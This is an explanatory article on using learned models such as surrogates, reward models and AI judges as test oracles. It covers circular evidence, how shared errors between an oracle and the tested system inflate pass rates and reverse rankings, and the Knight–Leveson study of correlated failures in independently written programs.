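# Learned surrogate models as test oracles, and the risk of circular evidence

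## What is a test oracle, and how does a learned model come to serve as one?

A test oracle is the procedure for deciding whether the program, model or design being tested (the *system under test*) has produced a correct output. Every test needs one. It may be a written rule, a stored answer, a laboratory measurement or a person's judgment. Increasingly, it is a trained model. Language models grade the answers of other language models, neural networks stand in for slow physical simulations, and learned simulators replace test tracks. A model is a *learned oracle* when testers treat its predictions as verdicts. Learned oracles are usually fast and inexpensive to run, but they may be wrong on the same inputs as the system under test, in which case a pass is little evidence that the output is correct.

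### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. The survey defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a test (what the tester did to the system and how the system responded) and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning it returns nothing for some tests. A looser version returns a number between 0 and 1, for cases where one can give only a probability that the behaviour is acceptable.

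Barr and colleagues contrast these real oracles with an ideal one, the *ground truth*, which covers every test and always gives the right answer. Nobody has it except in trivial cases. In practice, people use the term for the best answer they can get, whether it comes from an experiment, running the program, a proof, or careful human judgment.

An oracle falls short of the ideal if it accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones. An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct outputs, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Few oracles are both, so two rates are useful for describing them. The true-pass rate, *s*, is the share of correct outputs that the oracle accepts. The false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of the tested system's wrong outputs that it accepts. A sound oracle has *f* = 0 and a complete one has *s* = 1. An oracle that accepts every output is complete but useless, because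 it also accepts every wrong output.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a good oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and a tester can check that answer against the calendar rule. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that some programs have no such rule to check against, because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". A program that computes a physical quantity nobody has measured is one example.

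Barr and colleagues sort the responses to this problem into four groups:

- A *specified* oracle checks the output against a formal description of what the program should do, such as the rule that a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it.
- A *derived* oracle gets its information from some other artefact: documentation, logs of past runs, an earlier version of the program, or a relation that must hold between several runs. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program for exponentials must return two numbers whose product is 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either number.
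- An *implicit* oracle catches failures that are failures in nearly any program, such as a crash.
- A *human* oracle is a person who looks at the output and decides.

Human judgment is the last resort and often the most expensive one, so a lot of research tries to avoid it. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concern specified oracles and 245 concern derived ones. Only 56 address what to do when no automatic oracle exists.

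A derived oracle that takes its expectations from the current code treats the current behaviour as correct. It will detect a later change that breaks something, as Mughal and Bilal observe, but it will miss a bug that is already there. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) raises the same worry about tests that language models write, because a test with the wrong expectation passes on the faulty code.

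### From the second program to the trained model

The *pseudo-oracle*, a forerunner of the learned oracle, was proposed by Davis and Weyuker in 1981 for programs whose right answers nobody knows. A second team writes another program for the same task, perhaps in a different programming language, and the tester runs both on the same input and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the tester gains some confidence, though how much depends on whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes, which later experiments examined. A related method, N-version programming, runs several such programs side by side and uses the majority output. Patel and Hierons (2018) note in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that comparing programs this way is very convenient because the tester needs no prior idea of what the result should be.

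A learned oracle can do the same job with training data in place of the second team. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviewed 22 studies of learned oracles, the earliest from 2002. In almost all of them, researchers collect labelled records of past runs or facts about the source code, fit a model to them (most often a neural network), and apply it to new cases. In 55% of the studies, the model predicts the expected output, which the test then compares with the actual output. In 27%, it predicts which relations between runs should hold, and in 18%, it predicts the test verdict.

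All of these are derived oracles in Fontes and Gay's classification, and they share the weakness of that class. A second team can read the requirements and notice that the first team misunderstood them, but a model fitted to input–output records has only those records to learn from. If the records come from the system under test and nobody has corrected them, the model will learn the system's faults as if they were intended behaviour.

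Language models complicate the use of learned models as oracles because they already contain a great deal of knowledge that nobody supplied for the test. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models. In 65, the model writes something that another mechanism then checks, typically an assertion (a line of code stating a condition the output must meet). In 16, the model itself gives the verdict. In 17 of the 83 studies, the verdict rests mainly on what the model learned in training, with no outside document to support it. The 2015 survey had no category for this, so Mughal and Bilal added one. They would ask of any such oracle what one could cite to defend its verdict. A tester using a specified oracle for the leap-year function can cite the calendar rule, but a tester relying on what a model learned in training can cite only the model.

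They also rank second programs by independence. A separately developed program comes first, then a comparison among existing programs, and last, agreement among several programs written by one language model. They acknowledge that this ranking is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates to support it. Still, it identifies independence as what Davis and Weyuker's second team had and a model that checks its own alternatives lacks.

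### Four kinds of learned oracle

A *surrogate model*, the broadest of the four terms, is a fast model that engineers train to approximate a slow evaluation. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a satellite company whose simulation of 24 hours in orbit takes about 84 minutes to run. Testing methods often call for hundreds or thousands of runs, and a thousand runs in sequence would take about 58 days. A surrogate fitted to a few runs gives approximate answers in a small fraction of the time.

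A *reward model* approximates human preferences. Developers of a chat assistant show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then train the assistant to give answers that score well. This training produces far more answers than people could read, so the reward model rates them instead.

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually following instructions written in ordinary prose. For example, it can inspect a mobile app's screen after a tap and decide whether the app responded properly. Mughal and Bilal suggest that testers in such settings often rely on the model's own expectations because no executable specification exists.

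A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next, given an agent's actions. A company developing a self-driving car can train one on recorded drives and then run the driving software inside it. When the software brakes, for example, the world model generates the next camera images. Engineers count the collisions that occur in the simulation. This approach is appealing largely because simulated collisions don't injure anyone.

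Sometimes a surrogate is used because labels do not exist. An image classifier in daily use processes images that nobody has labelled. *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes manual labelling as the most reliable remedy but an expensive one. The paper's surrogate instead derives properties that correct classifications should have, partly from the training data and partly from rules that experts write, and marks any classification that violates one of them as a failure.

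### Proposing a test and deciding the verdict

Testers can use the same surrogate to propose what to test next or to decide whether a test passed, which are very different jobs.

The satellite project used its surrogate to propose test inputs. One requirement was that the satellite's orientation stay within 2 degrees of its target for the whole 24 hours. Menghi and colleagues' method fits a surrogate to a few runs of the original simulation, searches the surrogate for an input that breaks the requirement, and runs any such input on the original simulation. If the violation is real, the engineers have found a fault. Otherwise, the method adds the new run to the data, refits the surrogate, and resumes the search. On five public benchmark models, the method found 23.9% more violations than an established tool that searches the original directly, in 31.3% less time. On the satellite, it took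 about four hours per violation, while the established tool found none in four hours.

In this arrangement, a false alarm wastes one simulation but can never enter the results as a fault, so the faults found are real whatever the quality of the surrogate. But if the surrogate wrongly rates a dangerous input as safe, the search may never propose it and the original simulation may never run it. A report that the search found no faults is therefore only as reliable as the surrogate that guided the search.

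*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes a method in which the surrogate's predictions are also used as some of the verdicts. The surrogate predicts a score for each test input, with a margin of error. A positive score is a pass and a negative one is a failure. With a margin of 2, a predicted score of 5 gives a range from 3 to 7, which is all positive, so the method records a pass without running the system. A predicted score of 1 gives a range from −1 to 3, which includes both failing and passing scores, so the system has to run. This is sensible as long as the margin is right. If the surrogate's error in some region is much larger than the margin, any false passes there enter the results and no later step catches them.

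Reward models and AI judges mostly do this second job, deciding verdicts. For example, an AI judge's grades may go directly into a published score. If the judge instead picked out fifty doubtful answers for a person to read, it would only be making proposals.

### Circular evidence

A standard example in philosophy shows what goes wrong when nothing outside the loop checks a verdict. Jonathan Vogel introduced it in 2000, and Barnett (2013) retells it day by day in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. Roxanne has never checked her car's fuel gauge and has no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, observes that the gauge reads "full", and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten,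 and she decides that the gauge is reliable.

Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong. Barnett thinks she made her mistake on the first day, because she wasn't justified in believing an unverified gauge about the fuel, let alone in believing that the gauge was accurate. His opponents accept her belief about the fuel, so they must find a later step that fails, which is hard.

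Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* offers a more useful diagnosis for testing. Before Roxanne first looks at the gauge, she can predict that every comparison will match, and a broken gauge would have given her the same ten matches out of ten. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and argues that an inquiry that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. A dipstick in the tank would be a real check because its reading could differ from the gauge's. But he also complains, fairly, that writers on the subject rarely explain what makes the dipstick independent. If someone had marked the dipstick by copying levels off the gauge, the two readings would match even if the gauge were wrong.

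Not all circularity is this bad. Titelbaum points out that our trust in our senses rests partly on earlier evidence from those same senses, and Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was mostly optimistic that we can justify relying on our sources of belief. Learned oracles, too, are seldom as circular as Roxanne's reasoning. A language model that grades its own answers will reject some of them, so its answers can fail the test. A pass still carries some information, and the amount depends on how large *f* becomes when the oracle and the system share errors.

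### Four routes to a circular verdict

An oracle's verdict can depend on the system it judges through a *common source*: both draw on the same data, base model or specification, and both inherit its errors. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives the example of one model that writes a skill for an AI agent, infers what the skill is for, generates the examples and judges them. A single misreading of the goal can then lead to a series of favourable assessments. Using a judge from another company may not help, because *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cautions that a different developer does not guarantee different training data.

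*Descent* is a closer relation, in which one model learned from the other's outputs. For example, developers may train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" and then use the teacher to grade the student. If the two agree, it may only be because the student inherited the teacher's way of deciding. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) extends this concern to the many models trained on data generated by other models.

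*Selection* can occur without shared ancestry. Optimising a system against an oracle favours outputs that the oracle scores highly, including those it scores too highly. A clear example is when a team trains an assistant to maximise a reward model's score and then reports that score as a measure of quality. A milder example, which *MMLA* (2026) lists among its dangerous loops, is choosing the best training checkpoint using the same episodes that later support the claim.

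The last route is *validation by another surrogate*, which leaves open whether the second surrogate is itself reliable. For example, a team might trust a small AI judge because its grades match those of a larger judge, even though nobody has compared the larger judge with people. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that uses language models to write and check exam questions, acknowledges the risk. It limits the checking model to matters such as relevance and ambiguity, and assigns the crucial roles to different model families. These precautions are prudent, but whether the questions have the right answers must still be established some other way.

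Good records of how each model was developed will expose many of these links, but they cannot show that no link exists. *SCAFFOLD* proposes drawing a graph that connects any two assessments with a known common origin or failure mode, and warns that a missing connection does not prove independence.

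## How much does a pass prove when the oracle and the tested system share errors?

How much a pass proves depends on three numbers: the tested system's true accuracy, *a*, and the oracle's two rates, *s* and *f*. Shared errors raise *f* because they make the oracle accept more of the system's wrong outputs. Epidemiologists worked out much of this arithmetic decades ago for imperfect diagnostic tests, and it applies almost unchanged to learned oracles.

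### The pass rate and the reliability of a pass

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so *a* = 0.80. The oracle accepts 95% of correct answers (*s* = 0.95) and 10% of the system's wrong ones (*f* = 0.10). It therefore passes 760 of the 800 correct answers and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. That makes 780 passes, a measured score of 78%. In general, the measured pass rate *m* is

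*m* = *a·s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

The first term is the share of outputs that are correct and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula to show that an AI judge's raw score is not a measure of the tested system's accuracy. In its simplest case, the judge accepts every output, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and the score is 100% however bad the system is.

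The chance that a passed output is correct is the first term divided by the total, *a·s*/*m*. In the example, this is 760/780, or 97%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from Bayes' rule.

Now suppose the oracle shares many of the system's errors and accepts 60% of its wrong answers. The system is the same, and the oracle still accepts 95% of correct answers, but 120 wrong answers now pass instead of 20. The score rises to 88%, and the chance that a passed answer is correct falls to 760/880, or 86%.

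| False-pass rate *f* | Measured score *m* | Chance that a passed answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 88% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 80% |

In the last row, a pass provides no evidence that an answer is correct, because 80% of the answers were already correct before the test. The odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1 before the test, and a pass multiplies them by *s*/*f*. With *f* = 0.10, the multiplier is 9.5 and the odds become 38 to 1. With *f* = 0.60, it is about 1.6 and the odds become about 6 to 1. When *f* equals *s*, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. A pass is therefore uninformative whenever the oracle accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones, even if it rejects some wrong outputs. Roxanne's comparisons of her fuel gauge with itself are the extreme case, in which both rates are 1.

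Rejections also become less reliable as *f* rises. With *f* = 0.10, the oracle rejects 220 answers, 40 of which (18%) are correct. With *f* = 0.60, it rejects 120, and the same 40 correct answers make up a third of them.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between *a·s*/*m* and *a* the *verifier gain*. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if a model retried each question until a verifier accepted an answer. In the example, the gain is 17 points when *f* = 0.10 and 6 points when *f* = 0.60. They tested the estimate on 144 pairings of a model with a verifier, and the predicted gains matched the real ones more closely as they allowed more retries, up to ten.

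In the second row of the table, where *f* = 0.20, the score equals the true accuracy, but the oracle misjudges 80 of the 1,000 answers. It passes 40 wrong answers and rejects 40 correct ones, and these errors cancel only at this accuracy. If the system got 600 answers right instead of 800, the same oracle would score it at 65%. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, the score is too high when *a* is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *a* is above it. With *f* = 0.10 the threshold is 0.67, so the oracle slightly underrates a system that is 80% accurate. With *f* = 0.60 the threshold is 0.92, and the oracle overrates the same system by eight points. A team that finds its judge's score matching a hand-checked accuracy on one system has therefore learned little about how accurately the judge will score the next one.

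### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

People usually describe an oracle by its accuracy, the share of verdicts it gets right. This is *a·s* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*), and for a good system the first term is much larger than the second. If a system is right 95% of the time, an oracle that accepts everything is also right 95% of the time.

Measuring *f* directly is better, but the measurement has to use wrong outputs from the system being tested. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers without seeing the answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Its *f* was therefore 0.32 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. The comparison is fair because it uses only problems on which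 every model gave at least one wrong answer. If *f* were 0.83 in the running example, the score would be about 93%, and a pass would raise the chance that an answer is correct only from 80% to 82%.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern with nearly every grader, so a common origin can't be the whole explanation. They also found that weak models' wrong answers often contradict themselves, which makes the errors easy to spot, while strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Common origins still matter, since Lu and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from related models. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, but choosing a grader from another family may help with errors missed because of a shared origin. It does much less about errors that are hard to spot.

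Artificial errors are easy to make by spoiling correct answers, but they may not resemble the mistakes that a capable system makes on its own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, reports that a reward model for mathematics called AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but also rejects 39.2% of correct ones, in tests where the wrong answers were synthetic corruptions. If these rates held for the example system, it would score 49%, and 99% of its passes would be correct. If the reward model instead accepted 60% of the system's own wrong answers, a pass would be almost worthless as evidence, because the model accepts correct answers at nearly the same rate (*s* is about 0.61).

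Even a rate measured on the right system averages over different kinds of error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) argue that a single pair of rates combines easy and hard cases, so they also let the rates vary with the judge's confidence. On real and synthetic tasks, this gave more accurate estimates of how often a system fails, especially when human labels were few.

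### When the weaker system gets the higher score

Many evaluations only ask which of two systems is better. If *s* and *f* are the same for both, the difference between their scores is

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*s* − *f*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

As long as *s* is larger than *f*, the better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks. If *f* is 0.60 for both systems, the one with 80% accuracy scores 88% and one with 75% accuracy scores 86.25%, so a true gap of 5 points becomes 1.75. With *f* = 0.10 for both, the gap would be 4.25 points. A smaller gap takes more test questions to detect.

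The order can reverse when only one of the systems shares the oracle's blind spots. Suppose *f* is 0.10 for the better system and 0.60 for the weaker one. The better system scores 78%, as before. The weaker system scores 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 86.25%, more than eight points higher. Any *f* above 0.27 for the weaker system reverses the order.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Gemma scored 76.6% and Qwen 71.8% by the answer key, but the judge's scores were 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen.

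Unlike the invented reversal, this one came mostly from *s*. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, while it accepted wrong answers at similar rates, about 61% for Qwen and 65% for Gemma. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put the models in the same wrong order. It accepted more of the wrong answers from Gemma 3, an older model from the same family, but it also rejected far more of its correct ones, so Gemma 3 scored lower. A judge therefore doesn't necessarily flatter a system from its own family, and a ranking is reliable only if both rates are stable across the systems being compared.

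A larger test does not fix this. On the mathematics questions in the same benchmark, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. Both judges nevertheless put Qwen ahead by about four points or more, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded a tie. These intervals account for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for judge errors that differ between the two models, so more questions would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

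Chen and colleagues found the same thing when human preferences were the ground truth. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models and used AI judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude's answer. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, a 90% interval computed from the raw verdicts never contained the true figure in 1,000 repetitions. The judges' quality also changed with the opponent. For GPT-5.2, *s* − *f* was about 0.46 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B, but each estimate is imprecise because it uses only 40 to 50 human labels.

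### How far can two models' errors overlap?

How large *f* can become depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for two models that judge the same fixed list of claims. Consider only the false claims. The first model accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second accepts a share *p*₂. *False agreement*, FA, is the share that both accept. These are the dangerous cases, since two models that agree give nobody a reason to look closer. The formula is

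FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from their correlation. The second term follows from the definition of correlation, because FA − *p*₁*p*₂ is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables and the square root is the product of their standard deviations.

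The error rates alone also set limits on FA, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit holds because two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. The lower limit is above zero only for very poor models. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 50%, at least 20% of false claims must be accepted by both.

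For good models, the bounds allow a wide range of overlap. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of false claims, but the true figure could be anything up to 5%. A correlation of 0.3 puts it at about 2.5%, five times the figure for independence. The correlation cannot exceed 0.69 at these error rates, so 0.3 is over 40% of the way from independence to complete overlap.

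If the first model is the system under test, which asserts the false claims it accepts, and the second is the oracle, then the false-pass rate is *f* = FA/*p*₁. If the system's error rate is 10% and the oracle's is 5%, *f* is 5% under independence and about 25% with a correlation of 0.3. It can't exceed 50%, because the oracle makes only half as many errors as the system. If the two models swap roles, so that the oracle is the less accurate one, the figures become 10%, 49% and 100%. An oracle that is less accurate than the system it grades can share all of the system's errors, which is a concern for anyone who wants to test a new, stronger model with an older one. Shared errors may also be more common in most real settings, because Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that the other has written.

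Finding the errors that models share requires ground truth, because agreement between the models can't reveal them. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) gives a short proof. It treats each model's answer as the sum of the right answer, an error that all the models share, and an error of the model's own. Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels both the right answer and the shared error. The rate at which the models disagree therefore depends only on their separate errors, and it would be the same if the shared error were huge or absent.

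Gun tested the idea on 15,600 annual reports of American companies. Four language models read the same selected passages and flagged reports that state a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. The full reading confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 cases where all four models had flagged one, but it also found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the rule for which passages to read. The full readings also came from language models, so the counts may be somewhat off, but a procedure that sent only disagreements to a person would have caught none of these misses.

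Some shared errors can be detected without labels because they involve a contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. FA is at least the rate at which this happens. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so it is weakest for models that are consistently wrong.

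### What "no failures in 300 tests" proves

Safety claims often rest on tests that found no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *q*, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. After 300 tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

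The rule assumes that anyone would notice a failure if it occurred. A guide for medical reviewers, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, tells readers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. With a learned oracle, the answer to the first question is 1 − *f*, the share of failures that the oracle catches. A test then reveals a failure with probability *q*(1 − *f*) instead of *q*, and the upper limit becomes

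3/(*n*(1 − *f*))

Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches…*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* therefore includes the chance that a test misses an infected animal.

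| False-pass rate *f* for the failure | Upper limit after 300 tests with no failure found | Tests needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 334 |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 750 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 6,000 |
| 1 | none | no number is enough |

At moderate values of *f*, the correction is manageable. An *f* of 0.60 requires two and a half times as many tests, though it would badly distort a comparison between two systems if it applied to only one of them. As *f* approaches 1, the limit grows without bound. If the oracle cannot detect a failure at all, more clean tests add no evidence that the failure is absent.

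An oracle with *s* = 0.95 would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 correct outputs, so a report of no failures normally means that somebody checked the flagged outputs and found nothing wrong. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinary programmes follow up each positive result in this way, which lets them assume that no false positives remain. The meaning of "positive" varies between fields. In Shen and colleagues' work it is a failure, so the true-positive rate is the share of failures caught, or 1 − *f*. In studies that grade answers, it is an answer judged correct, so *f* is the false-positive rate.

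The hardest part is estimating *f*. For ordinary mistakes, a team can check a few hundred of the system's wrong answers and see how many the oracle catches. If nobody has seen the failure in question, there are no examples to check. The team can plant artificial ones, but these may be easier to detect than real ones. The corrected rule is therefore most useful for calculating how large *f* must be to support a given claim. For example, a team that wants to claim a failure rate below 2% from 300 clean tests needs some reason to think that the oracle would catch at least half of such failures.

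### A score, a ranking and the absence of a failure

An absolute score, a ranking and a claim that some failure is absent can all come from the same verdicts, but shared errors undermine them to different degrees.

Shared errors can distort an absolute score only to a limited extent, because *f* affects only the wrong outputs. With *a* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.95, the score must lie between 76% and 96%, whatever *f* is. Raising *a* to 0.99 narrows that range to between about 94% and 95%. Estimating the true accuracy from the score requires both *s* and *f* for this system, and measuring them requires audit labels.

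Ranking systems doesn't require knowing *s* or *f*. Both rates can be mediocre, as long as each is the same for all the systems and *s* is larger than *f*. A heavily biased judge can therefore rank a group of unrelated systems correctly. But if one of them learned from the judge, or its developers tuned it to score well with the judge, the assumption of equal rates is hard to defend, and a close result is very weak evidence that one system is better.

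Whether passes show that a rare failure is absent depends on *f* for that failure alone, however well the oracle detects other errors. In the first example, 20 of the 200 wrong answers pass. If all 20 contain the same fault and the oracle never detects it, overall *f* is still 0.10, the score is still off by only two points, and 97% of passes are still correct. The oracle would also rank the system correctly against others with the same rates. But *f* for this fault is 1, so the team could report 1,000 tests without a single detected instance, even though one answer in fifty contained the fault.

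## Do separately written programs and tests fail independently?

Separately written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, whether the programmers are people who never met or different AI models. A second program is still a useful check, because it catches many of the first one's failures. Tests that a language model writes after reading the code are a poorer check, because the model often takes the code's wrong outputs as the expected results.

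### The Knight–Leveson experiment

By the early 1980s, engineers were building critical systems on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The Airbus A310, for example, had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. Some researchers also proposed using such pairs as pseudo-oracles, accepting any output on which the two programs agreed. Two earlier experiments had judged correctness this way, so their results relied on the same assumption.

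Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on 15 conditions such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results.

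Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference "gold" program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

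One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71. If a tester had used either Irvine program as the oracle for the Virginia one, the oracle would have been wrong on every input where the Virginia program failed. But Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even when their wrong results differed, so comparing the results directly might still have exposed some of the failures.

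One of the shared faults was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by treating one point as the vertex of an angle. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, with the vertex in the middle, or 0 degrees, with the vertex at one end. More than one programmer forgot the same one of these two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs on which the second failed. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for this mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

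The gold program was itself a fallible oracle. Researchers had run it on several million test cases in an earlier project, and a team at Virginia had reviewed its code closely, but nobody had proved it correct. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, but argue that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion. Their argument seems to hold even if the gold program had shared a fault with only 20 of the 27 student programs. The seven correct programs would have appeared to fail together, but the other 20 really would have been failing together. An imperfect reference can therefore make the failure counts wrong without making the assumption of independence more plausible.

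### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main objection was that the programs came from a casual process. Students wrote them, the admission test had only 200 cases, and the specification was six pages long. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by one of the critics, John Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs. They also pointed out that the students had tested their own programs before the admission test. More testing might not have helped much. In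 another study, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures, perhaps because people who choose test data overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also said that their own experiments had produced different results. In one at the University of California, Los Angeles, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had not tested for independence. The group's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led team that included Kelly had analysed 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

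Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions give *similar* wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has failed too. That is a good reply for an aircraft, but Joseph's point matters for testing, because a tester who compares programs can detect a failure when their wrong answers differ.

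Later experiments partly supported the critics. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a flight-control project with a stricter process, in which no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 programs. A majority vote among three of these programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, compared with only four times less often in the NASA experiment. A better process therefore reduces shared failures, but this doesn't show that the programs fail independently.

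No feasible experiment could establish independence for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true figure is ten times in 100 million hours, the programs do not fail independently, but a reasonable chance of seeing even one joint failure would require over 1,000 years of testing. Experiments can show that programs are not independent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but a test with no joint failures is usually too short to show that they are.

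### Why programmers who never met fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, a year before Knight and Leveson's paper. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x*, if we draw the program at random from all those that programmers might write for the task. If two authors have no contact, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

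E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Two programs can therefore fail independently on each input and still fail together more often than expected from their overall failure rates.

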